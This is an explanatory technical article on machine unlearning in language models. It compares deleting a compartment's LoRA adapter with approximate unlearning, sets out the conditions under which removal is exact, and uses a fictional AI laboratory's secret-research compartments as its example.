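# Deleting a Compartment's Adapter Versus Approximate Unlearning: What Each Removes From a Language Model

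## Compartments, adapters and the two ways to take knowledge back

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular training data from a model that has already learned from it. This is hard because training turns documents into small changes spread over the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, rather than storing them as records that can be erased. Deleting the documents afterwards leaves the weights unchanged. An organisation that knows in advance which knowledge it may have to withdraw can instead leave the main model alone and train that knowledge into an adapter, a small separate set of weights that attaches to the model when needed. To withdraw the knowledge, the organisation deletes the adapter.

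The choice matters most where AI systems work with secrets, as in AI laboratories, whose own research agents now handle unpublished methods.

### Why a laboratory divides up its research

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Examples include new network architectures, ways of cleaning training data and recipes for fine-tuning. For language models released between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Stealing a file of model weights gives a thief one working model, but stealing a training method lets them improve every model they build afterwards, provided they have the hardware and staff to use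 it.

Ideas are also harder to guard than weights. They sit in code, documents, chat logs and people's heads, and some of the best can be explained in a few sentences of conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartmentalization their central principle. This means splitting the secrets into separate bodies, giving only named people access to each, and controlling what passes between them, so that a thief who gets into one compartment gets only some of the secrets.

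They set out five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger adversary, from an amateur with $1,000 to a state operation with up to $1 billion. Level one is ordinary computer security with no compartments. At level two, managers share sensitive work only with the teams that need it. Level three adds formal compartments, with codewords, lists of authorised people and logs of what crosses the boundary. Level four gives each compartment its own encryption keys. Level five puts the most sensitive compartments in separate buildings, with staff who each belong to only one compartment.

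An appendix follows one fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, through all five levels. She works on training data and wants to know how a secret training recipe depends on the data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level three, she gets only a sanitised summary of the recipe, through a logged channel.

That appendix covers people, files, networks and keys, but has no measure for an AI model with a compartment's contents stored in its weights. Elsewhere in the report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a whole codebase, through training or search, can pass one team's secrets to a user from another team, bypassing the access controls. From level two upwards, they also recommend that a laboratory review any use of highly sensitive insights as training data and keep the resulting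 models inside the same security boundary. The recommendation does not cover what should happen to such a model when the compartment closes.

Nobody can wipe a researcher's memory, so laboratories usually rely on non-disclosure agreements and cooling-off periods to protect what their researchers know. When a language model has learned a secret, the laboratory can delete the weights that store it, if it knows which ones they are.

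### How knowledge gets into weights, and how LoRA keeps it apart

A language model is mostly a long series of multiplications by matrices of numbers called weights. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm works out how each weight contributed to the error and shifts all the weights slightly to reduce it. After many such steps, a document has left traces across much of the network, and each weight carries traces of many documents, with no index of which weights were changed by which document. Even so, *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) points out that an outsider who can only send queries to a model can often recover information about its training data, for instance with a membership inference attack, which tests whether a given text was in the training set.

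Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft, puts new learning somewhere else. It freezes each original weight matrix W and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A:

W' = W + BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the correction BA is initially zero and the adapted model is identical to the base model. Training changes only A and B. For an input x, the layer computes Wx + BAx, with a constant scaling factor on the second term. Without that term, the layer computes exactly Wx again, because training did not change W.

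A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A have 65,536 weights each, or 131,072 together, which is 1/128 of the original. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count as the rank times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions, compared with their product for the full matrix. If four such matrices are adapted in each layer of a 32-layer model, the complete adapter has 128 pairs of B and A. Together they have 16,777,216 weights, the same number as one of the original matrices. At two bytes per weight, the adapter is a file of about 34 megabytes.

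Hu and colleagues reported similar figures for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. With rank 4 and only two kinds of matrix adapted, the file for one task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred specialised versions would take about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. They tested the adapters on tasks such as summarising conversations and turning questions into database queries, which is different from testing how well a small adapter holds a large body of new knowledge.

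Because adapters are small and share one base model, an organisation can keep a separate one for each compartment. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) divides documents into groups by who may read them, trains one LoRA adapter on each group, and uses a selector to pick the most relevant adapter from those the user may use. In the paper's hospital example, a cardiologist and a finance officer ask the same question about the cost of a visit, and only the cardiologist's answer draws on patient records.

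In one experiment, 21 websites served as 21 access groups, and four different 7-billion-weight models completed documents from them. The results were measured in perplexity, a score of prediction error on which 1 is perfect. The Mistral model scored 1.9 with the right adapter allowed and 28.2 with it barred. For Llama-2 the figures were 2.4 and 15.2. When the right adapter was barred, the models used the next most relevant adapter, from a different website, rather than the base model alone. A badly matched adapter can itself make predictions worse, so the gap probably overstates how much knowledge the barred adapter held, though the direction of the effect is clear.

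### Three meanings of revoking access

A request to revoke access to a compartment may mean any of three things, and each requires different work.

One agent may lose its right to use a compartment's adapter while others keep theirs, for example when a contractor's project ends or a research agent moves to another task. The laboratory then stops serving the adapter to that agent. The file stays in place, the other agents keep using it, and an administrator can restore access later. This is ordinary access control and changes no weights.

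If the compartment closes for everyone, the laboratory deletes the adapter and every copy and backup of it. Nobody can load the adapter again, and the base model and other adapters don't need to change. The deletion request covers the knowledge stored in the compartment, but it does not by itself cover what people or agents made with that knowledge while the compartment was open.

The most demanding request is to make the laboratory's models what they would have been if nobody had ever trained on the data. A regulator, a court, or a partner whose documents the laboratory had no right to train on might make this request. It covers the adapter and everything derived from it. For a single document in a larger adapter, Fleshman and colleagues meet the request by retraining the affected adapter on the remaining documents. In their experiments, that meant retraining less than 0.1% as many weights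 as the base model has. The request is much harder to meet for a skill that has spread to other models.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give an example close to a laboratory's situation. A developer trains a model on worked mathematical solutions that it was not authorised to use, and later has to remove them. Making the model fail on those questions would be easy, but the data would still have an influence if the solutions had improved the model's general reasoning and this still helped it solve other hard problems. The model may keep that skill only if it would have had it without the solutions.

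### The retrained reference

The full training data D consists of the forget set F, which must be removed, and the retain set R, which is everything else. The retrained reference is the model that the same training procedure would have produced from R alone. Researchers judge every kind of removal by comparison with this reference.

Removal is exact when the resulting model is identical to the retrained reference, or identically distributed, meaning that each possible outcome has the same probability. The definition includes the second case because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random, so two retraining runs on the same data end with different weights. Retraining from scratch is exact by definition, but few can afford it for a large model. Cheaper exact methods exist, but as *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes, they typically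 need a particular training procedure from the start, so they can't be used on a pretrained model built without it. Adapters are also a way to prepare for removal in advance, and the next section covers the conditions that determine whether deleting one is exact.

Approximate unlearning changes the trained model so that it comes close to the retrained reference. The formal version given by Yoon and colleagues requires the distance between the two distributions, under a chosen measure, to stay below some tolerance. The survey *SoK* (2026) observes that most methods for large models come with no proof that they meet any such tolerance. Researchers instead run the method and measure how the model behaves. Yoon and colleagues reasonably object that much of what is called unlearning does not aim at the reference. For example, training a model to refuse questions on a subject changes what it will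 answer, but a model that had never been trained on the subject might behave differently, for instance by guessing.

Certified unlearning adds the missing proof. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, borrowed its form from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about any one record. Let U be the unlearned model and V the retrained reference. The certificate states that for every set S of possible models

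Pr[U in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[V in S] + δ

and that the same holds with U and V exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, removal is exact. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no test of the model can come out a given way more than about 10.5% more often, in relative terms, after unlearning than after retraining.

Checking that the new weights lie near the retrained ones is not enough, as Guo and colleagues show with a small example. In their linear model, each training example affects one weight of its own, which stays at zero if the example was never there. If an unlearning method shrinks that weight to almost zero, the model is very close to the retrained one by any measure of distance, yet anyone who looks at the weight can tell that the example was in the training data. Their own method for linear models corrects the weights and relies on random noise, added during training, to hide the small remaining error.

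The proof depends on mathematical properties that linear models have and deep networks lack. Sarmasarkar and colleagues count only a few certified methods for deep networks, and *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) states that the classical guarantees do not carry over to language models when all their weights are involved. According to *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (2026), methods without proofs have therefore become the default for large models.

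Methods without a proof also did worse when tested. Sarmasarkar and colleagues repeatedly trained and unlearned models on images and on Shakespeare's text, each time choosing at random which batches of data to include and then remove. An auditor then tried to guess those batches from the unlearned model. The more often the guesses were right, the larger ε had to be. For the certified methods, the audit could show only that ε was above very small values. For the unproved methods, it often showed that ε was above 50 or 60. Since e^50 is about 5 followed by 21 zeros, a guarantee of that size rules out practically nothing.

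Laboratories train language models in stages, and the order of the stages affects the result, which complicates the yardstick. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, took models that had seen the same data in different orders and applied the same unlearning steps to each, using only the forget set. For a simple linear model, they proved that the predictions drift apart exponentially as the steps continue, so at most one of two such models can stay near the reference. In language models of 1 to 14 billion weights, the damage to scores on a school mathematics test varied by more than 20% with the order of training. A laboratory that trained a secret into its main model without recording when therefore cannot count on unlearning with only the forget set to return the model to the state it would have been in without the secret. The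 result does not apply to methods that use the retain set or that arrange the training for later removal.

### A laboratory with three compartments

A fictitious laboratory has one base model and three compartments. Compartment A holds its methods for cleaning training data, and B holds its techniques for running models cheaply. C holds an unpublished training method that reaches a given level of performance with much less computing power. The laboratory froze the base model and trained a separate LoRA adapter on each compartment's documents. A research agent is a running copy of the base model with tools, and an agent cleared for C also has C's adapter loaded. The laboratory believes that the base model's training data included none of C's documents.

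C's agents have worked with the method for six months. They have run experiments, written code and reports, and answered questions from staff. The systems around them have saved much of this work. One team merged C's adapter into the weights of a copy of the base model to get faster responses. Another team trained a smaller, cheaper model on answers from C's agents.

Now the laboratory has to close C. The forget set is the documents it used to train C's adapter. If it had trained the base model on those documents along with everything else, it would have to retrain that model or settle for approximate unlearning. Instead, it has an adapter file of about 34 megabytes, which it can delete right away, as well as a merged model, a smaller model and six months of saved work.

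## What deleting an adapter guarantees, and on what conditions

After the laboratory deletes the adapter for compartment C, it still has the base model and the adapters for A and B. The removal is exact if those three files are what the laboratory would have had without C's documents. This follows almost directly from how the laboratory trained the files, but only under several conditions, some of which are easy to break without noticing.

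### Why nothing of C remains

Write the training of compartment j's adapter as

P_j = Train(base, D_j, seed_j)

Here D_j is the compartment's set of documents, and seed_j is a number that fixes the random choices, such as the adapter's starting weights and the order of the documents. "Train" stands for the procedure, including its rank, learning rate and number of steps. After the laboratory deletes P_C, it holds

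base, Train(base, D_A, seed_A), Train(base, D_B, seed_B)

D_C does not appear in any of these. A laboratory that never had C's documents and followed the same procedure with the same seeds would produce the same three files, bit for bit. With new seeds, its files would follow the same distribution, so the removal would still be exact. The argument does not depend on the size of the model or on how thoroughly C's adapter learned its documents, and it does not require testing the model's behaviour.

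Each compartment needs its own seed only for the bit-for-bit version of the guarantee. Suppose the laboratory took all its random numbers from one long list and trained A, then C, then B. C's training would use up part of the list, so B's adapter would be trained with different numbers than in a run without C. B's weights would differ between the two runs, but they would come from the same probability distribution.

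Computer security has an older name for this kind of separation, non-interference. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) define it for language models in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*. If two training sets agree on the compartments a user may read, the models trained on them must give that user the same distribution of answers to every query, whatever the other compartments contain. To achieve this, they trained a separate small module on each compartment. The obvious alternative, training one model for every combination of permissions, needs up to 2^m models for m compartments, which is more than a million for 20. Compared with a model trained only on public data, their design improved perplexity by 38% on text and 44% to 62% on code, and slowed the model by at most 1.9%.

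Non-interference protects against a user who sends queries while the forbidden module still exists. Deletion also protects against someone who later steals every remaining file, because none of those files depends on D_C.

### What breaks when a condition fails

A toy model made of single numbers shows why each condition is needed. Each document is a number, and training means averaging documents. The base is trained on 8 and 12, so it equals 10. A compartment's adapter is the number added to the base to get the average of that compartment's documents. Compartment A's documents are 12 and 14, so its adapter is +3. B's are 7 and 9, so its adapter is −2. C has one document, 16, so its adapter is +6.

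The table shows what the laboratory has left after deleting C's adapter. The first row shows the correct result, which a run without C would also give. In every other row, one condition has failed.

| What happened before the deletion | Base | A's adapter | B's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions held | 10 | +3 | −2 |
| The base's training data included C's document | 12 | +1 | −4 |
| The base changed while C's adapter was training | 13 | +3 | −2 |
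| A's training data included an answer from C's agent | 10 | +4 | −2 |
| A team merged C's adapter into a copy of the base | 10, and a copy at 16 | +3 | −2 |
| C's results decided a setting for every adapter | 10 | +1.5 | −1 |

**The base must never have seen C's documents.** If C's 16 was in the base's training data, the base is 12, and it stays 12 after C's adapter is deleted. The other two adapters are also wrong, because each was trained to correct this base instead of one trained without 16. Testing A's finished model would not reveal the problem, since the base plus A's adapter gives 13 either way.

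A base trained on no data would satisfy this condition completely, but it would not be much use. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of image classifier that allow exact deletion. One used hand-designed filters, so its guarantee covered every weight, but it classified only 49% of a standard set of images correctly. The other used a frozen, pretrained network and classified 98% correctly, but its guarantee covered only the data added after pretraining. The guarantee for any adapter on a pretrained language model is limited in the same way.

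**The base stayed frozen.** In the table, the base changed from 10 to 13 because half of C's correction went into it, and C's adapter held only the other half. This can happen when a team trains some of the base's own layers along with the adapter and saves them to the shared model. A's adapter now gives 16 instead of 13 because it was made for a base of 10.

**No other adapter used C's documents or outputs.** A's team broke this condition without opening C's folder when it added a useful answer from one of C's agents, "16", to its own training data. This is probably the easiest condition to break in a laboratory whose agents constantly write reports.

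**Nobody merged the adapter into other weights.** The merged copy contains the +6 and keeps it when the separate file disappears.

**No shared choice depended on C.** Suppose the laboratory applies either the full correction or half of it to every adapter, whichever works better on average across the compartments. If including C's results changes the choice from full to half, A's and B's adapters will differ from what they would have been without C, even though neither team used anything from C.

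### Two published versions of the guarantee

AdapterSwap, which uses a separate adapter for each access group, relies on this argument. To remove a single document, Fleshman and colleagues retrain the affected adapter on its remaining documents. They tested this method by giving the model the first half of each removed document, before and after retraining, and measuring its perplexity on the second half.

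| Base model (7 billion weights) | Perplexity before removal | Perplexity after removal | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1.7 | 25.8 | 15 times |
| Mistral | 1.4 | 15.4 | 11 times |
| Llama-2 | 1.8 | 11.9 | 6.6 times |
| Falcon | 2.9 | 13.4 | 4.6 times |

The models had nearly memorised the documents and could not complete them after the adapter was retrained. The removal is exact because the new adapter was never trained on the documents. An approximate method might produce similar numbers, so the numbers alone do not show that the removal was exact. The documents were also public web pages, so the base models' pretraining may have included them, and retraining an adapter cannot change that. The experiments date from 2024 and used models that are small by today's standards, but this matters little because the argument does not depend on size.

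All of the adapters started from the same random seed, 42, because adapters initialized differently do not combine well. Sharing a seed does not violate the conditions for the deletion guarantee, as long as nobody chose the seed by looking at the data.

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) states the guarantee more formally, as Guarantee G2, and presents adapter deletion as one of several ways to honour a deletion request. Deleting the adapter removes the group's influence on the weights if the base was strictly frozen, nobody merged the adapter into it, and training on the group's data updated only that group's adapter. A note at the end of the paper limits the guarantee to the adapter stage, so it doesn't cover what the base learned earlier. The preconditions also don't cover other adapters trained on the group's outputs, or settings chosen with the group's data.

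X's experiments test a different method, called replay, which logs every training step and later repeats the steps without the examples to be forgotten. In a controlled run with a tiny language model on an ordinary processor, replay produced exactly the same weights as training without those examples. None of the experiments involved deleting an adapter, so G2 rests on its proof, which is a short argument about which weights changed and is sufficient without an experiment.

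After the deletion, X recommends a "retain-tune", a short period of further training on the retain set. In this design the model may use many adapters at once, so removing one can disturb how the others work together. Exact removal does not require repairing this, because the retrained reference would lack that adapter too. The extra training moves the model away from the reference, which never had it. It may make the model more useful, and it restores nothing of the deleted group if its data and settings are free of that group's influence. A laboratory that wants to claim exact removal should skip the retain-tune or keep a copy of the model from before it.

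The same paper suggests periodically combining many small adapters into one to make the model faster. If C's adapter is part of such a combination, the laboratory has to delete the original file, discard the combined adapter, and build a new one from the remaining adapters.

### Dependencies outside the adapter files

A system with many adapters needs a router, a small model that chooses an adapter for each query. Fleshman and colleagues fit theirs on sample documents from every compartment. They turn each sample into a list of 768 numbers, use the compartment labels to find the few directions that best separate the compartments, and model each compartment as a cloud of points in that smaller space. This gives at most two directions for three compartments and only one for two, so a router fitted on A, B and C differs from one fitted on A and B even in its number of dimensions. After C's adapter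 is deleted, the router fitted on all three still contains the approximate position and spread of C's documents. It may also send a query to A that a router fitted only on A and B would have sent to B.

Tiwari and colleagues identify the same weakness in systems that block access without deleting anything. Even if a router activates only permitted modules, its choice among them can reveal something about the forbidden data it was partly trained on. Their own routers use information only from compartments that the user may read. When a compartment is deleted, the remedy is to refit the router without it. Fleshman and colleagues point out that refitting takes little compute, but they make this point about adding new adapters. For data removal, they say that only the affected adapter needs retraining, which is not quite enough to make the removal exact.

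To save memory, a laboratory could also share one of LoRA's two thin matrices across all its adapters and train only the other separately. If it trained the shared matrix on every compartment, C's documents helped to shape a matrix that remains after C's adapter is deleted. Using untrained random numbers for the shared matrix avoids this problem. AdapterFusion, an earlier method, trains an extra layer to combine the adapters' outputs, and Fleshman and colleagues note that the adapters can't be removed efficiently because this layer depends on them.

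The order of training can also create a link. In the toy model, suppose the laboratory trained B's adapter while C's was attached. Training started from 16 instead of 10, so B's adapter had to be −8 to reach B's average of 8. After the laboratory deletes C's adapter, the base with B's adapter gives 2 instead of 8, an error large enough that B's team would notice it. If the laboratory instead started B's adapter as a copy of C's and then trained it on B's documents with only the base attached, the adapter might work well and still carry traces of C.

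#### Settings chosen with C's data

Hyperparameters are the settings a team chooses before training, such as the learning rate or an adapter's rank. A team usually tries several values and keeps the best, so the chosen value depends on the data and can reveal something about it. In *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, Papernot and Steinke (2021) trained a simple classifier on 40 points, with one setting that controlled how heavily mistakes counted. After they added 8 unusual points, the best value was about 8. Without those points, raising the setting only made the classifier worse. So anyone who saw the chosen value could guess whether the unusual points had been in the data.

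They built the example to make the effect visible, and they describe hyperparameters as a narrow channel because a single number can carry little information. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) supports this. In its test closest to practice, choosing the settings leaked hardly anything beyond what the training algorithm leaked. However, that algorithm added random noise to hide individual records, which ordinary LoRA training does not do. An outsider is unlikely to learn a secret training method from the rank of another team's adapter, but that rank can still make a claim of exact removal false.

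The simplest precaution is to choose the settings without using any compartment's data. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide to private training, recommends tuning on similar public data, or using reasonable default values if there is none.

A laboratory that has already used C's data can check whether the data made a difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do this for their image classifiers. They store the margin by which each choice won and, after a deletion, recheck only the choices that were close enough to change. In 2,400 deletion requests on three image datasets, the result always matched full retraining, apart from rounding errors.

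The same idea works for adapters if the laboratory saved its test scores. Suppose it compared two ranks and found errors of 2.0 for A, 2.0 for B and 4.0 for C at rank 8, and 2.1, 2.2 and 3.0 at rank 16. Rank 16 has the lower average error with all three compartments (2.43 against 2.67), but rank 8 has the lower average without C (2.00 against 2.15). The laboratory would then have to retrain A's and B's adapters at rank 8 for the removal to be exact. If rank 16 had been better in both cases, the laboratory could keep its existing adapters for A and B.

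#### Duplicates and shared vocabulary

Before training, most developers remove duplicate texts, because models memorise repeated passages more easily. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, found that this step can make whether one record is kept depend on another record. In their attack on image classifiers, the attacker adds a copy of a target image with the wrong label. If the target is in the training data, a filter that removes every copy of a duplicated image deletes both. Otherwise, the added copy stays and the model learns the wrong label, which the attacker can detect. The attack found 98% of the targets that were present, with one false alarm in 10,000, compared with 2.7% for a standard attack. The researchers also describe a version for text that could reveal a missing word in a known document, such as the medical condition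 on a form.

The same thing can happen between compartments without an attacker. Suppose A and C both contain a memo on filtering web pages, and the laboratory removes duplicates across all its compartments, keeping only C's copy. A's adapter is then never trained on the memo, and after C closes, no remaining adapter has learned it. In a run without C, the memo would have stayed in A, so its absence from A's adapter is a trace of C.

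Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates, because the privacy risks of keeping them are worse. A laboratory with compartments can remove duplicates within each compartment separately. Then A's adapter learns the memo from A's own copy and keeps it after C closes. C's data has still been removed exactly, because A had its own copy. But if the memo was supposed to be secret to C, the secret is still in A. X deals with this by searching for near-copies and paraphrases of the forget set and adding them to it. In this example, the laboratory would then have to retrain A's adapter too.

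The tokenizer, which splits text into the units a language model reads, can be another shared dependency. Developers usually build it from the most frequent character sequences in their data. Debenedetti and colleagues mention that GPT-2's tokenizer contains individual people's Reddit usernames. If the laboratory added C's codewords to the shared vocabulary so that the model could handle them better, deleting the adapter will not remove them.

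### When the request depends on the model

Most guarantees of exact removal assume that nobody looked at the model before deciding what to delete. In practice, people often ask for deletion because of something they learned from the model. Researchers call such requests adaptive.

Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) show in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* how SISA, an exact method, can fail here. SISA splits the training data at random into several parts, trains a model on each part and combines their predictions by vote. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose part contained it.

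In their example, every record appears twice in the data, and SISA splits the data into three parts. Each model memorises only its own part. The vote is right only if two models have memorised the record, which happens when its two copies land in different parts, as they do for about two thirds of the records. Suppose someone then deletes every record that the system gets right. Each remaining record has both copies in the same part, so the system gets them all wrong. Real retraining would split the remaining data again and get about two thirds right. The results differ because the system's answers revealed the random split, and SISA kept using that split after the deletion.

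Gupta and colleagues also broke the guarantee for neural networks on three sets of images, this time with the individual models public. They used each model's confidence on an image to guess which part the image belonged to. Adding a modest amount of random noise during training stopped the attack.

They add that methods are already safe if they use no randomness or draw all their random numbers after the request. Deleting a whole compartment comes close to this because a document's compartment depends on who may read it, so there is no random split to discover. However, the remaining adapters keep their old seeds, which matters if randomness in training influences which compartment is deleted.

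Suppose two compartments have equally good documents, each adapter independently has an even chance of turning out well, and the laboratory keeps the compartment with the better adapter. The adapter it keeps is good three times out of four, because it is bad only if both are, but an adapter retrained on the same documents with new seeds would be good only half the time. This difference disappears if the laboratory fixes the seeds in advance and counts them as part of the procedure, because a rerun would then give the same adapter. It also does not arise if C closes for an outside reason, such as the end of a contract, or because of how C's own adapter behaved.

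Chourasia and Shah (2023), in *Forget Unlearning*, make the more basic objection that even perfect retraining can reveal a deleted record. In their example, the model is the sum of the records, which are either −2, −1 and 2 (sum −1) or −2, 1 and 2 (sum 1). If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative record asks for deletion, and otherwise everyone with a positive record does. Retraining then gives 2 in the first case and −2 in the second, so someone who knows how people react and sees only the final number can tell whether −1 or 1 was deleted. The record is revealed because it influenced which others remained.

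This can happen with whole compartments. If C's method makes B's techniques for running models cheaply unnecessary, the laboratory may close B as well, and B's absence then reveals something about C. More seriously, C's agents may have advised A's team on which documents to drop, so that A's training data depend on C even though they contain nothing from it. Deleting C's adapter does not change which documents A's team dropped. The information revealed is usually small compared with the documents themselves, but retraining on the remaining data does not remove it.

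Chourasia and Shah also prove that a method can pass the usual test at every release and still reveal a deleted record over many releases if it secretly keeps intermediate results computed from that record. In an adapter system, these results could be saved checkpoints of C's adapter or the sample vectors used for the router.

Exact deletion also does not protect against someone who saw the system before the deletion. Bhattacharjee and colleagues deleted a random tenth of the training data from each of 256 small classifiers. An attacker with only the new model did no better than chance at identifying the deleted records. With both the old and new models, the attacker scored 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Similarly, anyone who saved answers from C's agents before the deletion still has them.

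### The conditions applied to compartment C

The laboratory believes that its base model was never trained on C's documents, and it can check this by comparing dates. If training of the base ended before anyone wrote down C's method, the condition holds. If the two overlapped, the laboratory has to search the base's training data. To confirm that the base stayed frozen, it can compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the base file from before C opened with one of the current file. If they match, no weight has changed.

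Dates also help show whether C influenced the other adapters. Suppose the laboratory trained B's adapter before C opened and has not changed it since. Nothing from C can have reached it, whether through documents, outputs, settings or advice. But suppose the laboratory retrained A's adapter in C's fourth month, and the new documents included a report by one of C's agents on which kinds of data work best with the secret method. The laboratory has to remove the report, even though it sits in A's folder and looks like ordinary work on data cleaning, and retrain A's adapter with settings that do not depend on C's results. If it removed duplicates across compartments before the fourth-month training, it should also restore any of A's documents that it dropped because C had a copy.

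The router is easier to deal with. The laboratory fits a new one on samples from A and B, then deletes the old one and C's samples. After those repairs, the base, the router and the two remaining adapters are what the laboratory would have had without C's documents, provided that the base passes its check and nothing learned from C influenced which of A's other documents the laboratory kept.

The copy of the base with the adapter merged in and the smaller model trained on answers from C's agents both fail the conditions. Neither needs the adapter file to run, so deleting the file will not affect how well they work.

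## Removing part of a compartment, and what removability costs

Deleting C's adapter removes everything the laboratory trained into it, but often the laboratory needs to remove only part of a compartment. Suppose C stays open and an outside partner withdraws the 20 documents it contributed to C's 10,000. As in AdapterSwap, the laboratory then has to train a new adapter on the other 9,980 and delete the old one.

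Most of the computing saved here comes from having fewer documents to train on, rather than from the adapter's small size. LoRA needs about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning (training all of a model's weights further on new data), according to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to its training software. Each document still has to pass through the whole base model.

For AdapterSwap, Fleshman and colleagues report that retraining one adapter took up to 80 times less compute than fine-tuning on the entire dataset. Their 21 websites held between 10,630 and 85,647 documents each, and 1,064,304 in total. If compute is proportional to the number of documents, retraining takes about 100 times less for the smallest website and 12 times less for the largest, so the reported figure of 80 is close to a best case. Retraining the adapter that holds a randomly picked document would take,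 on average, about one eighteenth of the compute of full fine-tuning, because most documents belong to the larger websites.

### Splitting the data before training

Retraining takes less compute on fewer documents, so a laboratory can divide a compartment further before training. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) developed this idea into SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. SISA randomly splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions by voting or averaging. Adaptive deletion requests can exploit this random split.

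Slicing reduces the compute needed for retraining within a shard. The developer adds the shard's data in stages, training the model on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2, and so on. Before adding each new slice, the developer saves a copy of the weights (a checkpoint).

To remove a document, the developer finds its shard and slice, loads the checkpoint from just before that slice, and repeats the training from there without the document. The other models never saw the document, so they don't need retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues also considered training another model to weigh the votes, but this improved accuracy only modestly, and the added model might need retraining after a deletion.

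With N documents in S equal shards, removing one document means retraining on N/S − 1 documents. If K documents scattered at random have to go at once, the expected number is

N(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

because (1 − 1/S)^K is the chance that a given shard contains none of them. The table applies this to C's 10,000 documents, without slicing.

| Documents withdrawn | 1 shard | 10 shards | 100 shards |
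|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9,999 | 999 | 99 |
| 20, scattered at random | 9,980 | about 8,760 | about 1,800 |
| 20, all in the same shard | 9,980 | 980 | 80 |

The 20 scattered documents fall in almost nine of the ten shards on average, so using ten shards saves very little retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the data that people are most likely to withdraw. For the laboratory, this means giving each partner or project its own shard before training.

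Slicing helps less, because retraining has to restart from the slice that contains the document. That means repeating only the last stage if the document is in the last slice, but retraining the whole shard if it is in the first. On average, slicing reduces the computation for retraining to 2/3 + 1/(3R) of what it would otherwise be, where R is the number of slices. Ten slices save 30%, and adding more can't raise the saving above a third.

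The removal is exact, but the retrained system it is compared against is also sharded. If a single model trained on all the data would have been better, the laboratory has a worse system from the first day, even if nobody ever requests a deletion.

The loss of accuracy depends on the task. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues removed data 4.6 times faster than by full retraining on shopping records and 2.5 times faster on pictures of house numbers, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories, removal was only 1.36 times faster, and the correct category was among the system's top five guesses 19 percentage points less often. Accuracy fell this much because each model had seen too few examples of each category. The drop was much smaller when the models started from a pretrained network. On another image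 task with ten shards, first-guess accuracy fell by about four percentage points and top-five accuracy by less than one. Adapters always start from a pretrained model, so this result is more relevant to the laboratory.

The speed advantage also disappeared once deletions exceeded about three times the number of shards, because most shards then needed retraining.

### Adapter versions of sharding

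#### Switching off layers

Retraining even one shard can take part of a system out of service. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) presents S3T, which can handle some deletions without retraining. It links the slices of a shard to different layers of the adapter.

With four slices, training has four stages. The first stage trains the LoRA matrices in the model's last layer on slice 1, with the adapter switched off in every other layer. The second freezes those matrices and trains the ones in the second-to-last layer on slices 1 and 2. The third and fourth stages continue in the same way, so each layer's matrices depend only on the slices introduced by that stage. If a document in slice 3 must be removed, the developer switches off the matrices from stages 3 and 4 and keeps using those from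 stages 1 and 2. Each stage can also train several layers.

A deletion from slice 1 would disable the whole adapter. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore train several copies with the slices in rotated orders:

| Order of the slices | Still usable after a deletion from slice 1 | Still usable after a further deletion from slice 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | none |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 4 |
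| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 4 | none |

The system uses the fourth copy after the first deletion and the third copy after the second. Four slices can be arranged in 24 orders, but the analysis shows that training more than four copies does not substantially increase the expected number of deletions before the system needs full retraining.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, S3T processed 1,000 deletion requests 2.8 times faster than SISA and 25 times faster than full retraining. These figures exclude the extra training before deployment. For language models with 7 to 13 billion weights, training in stages gave scores mostly within two points of ordinary training, and 3.3 points lower in the worst case. The models were trained on instruction-following data, so these scores don't measure how well the method stores a large body of new facts.

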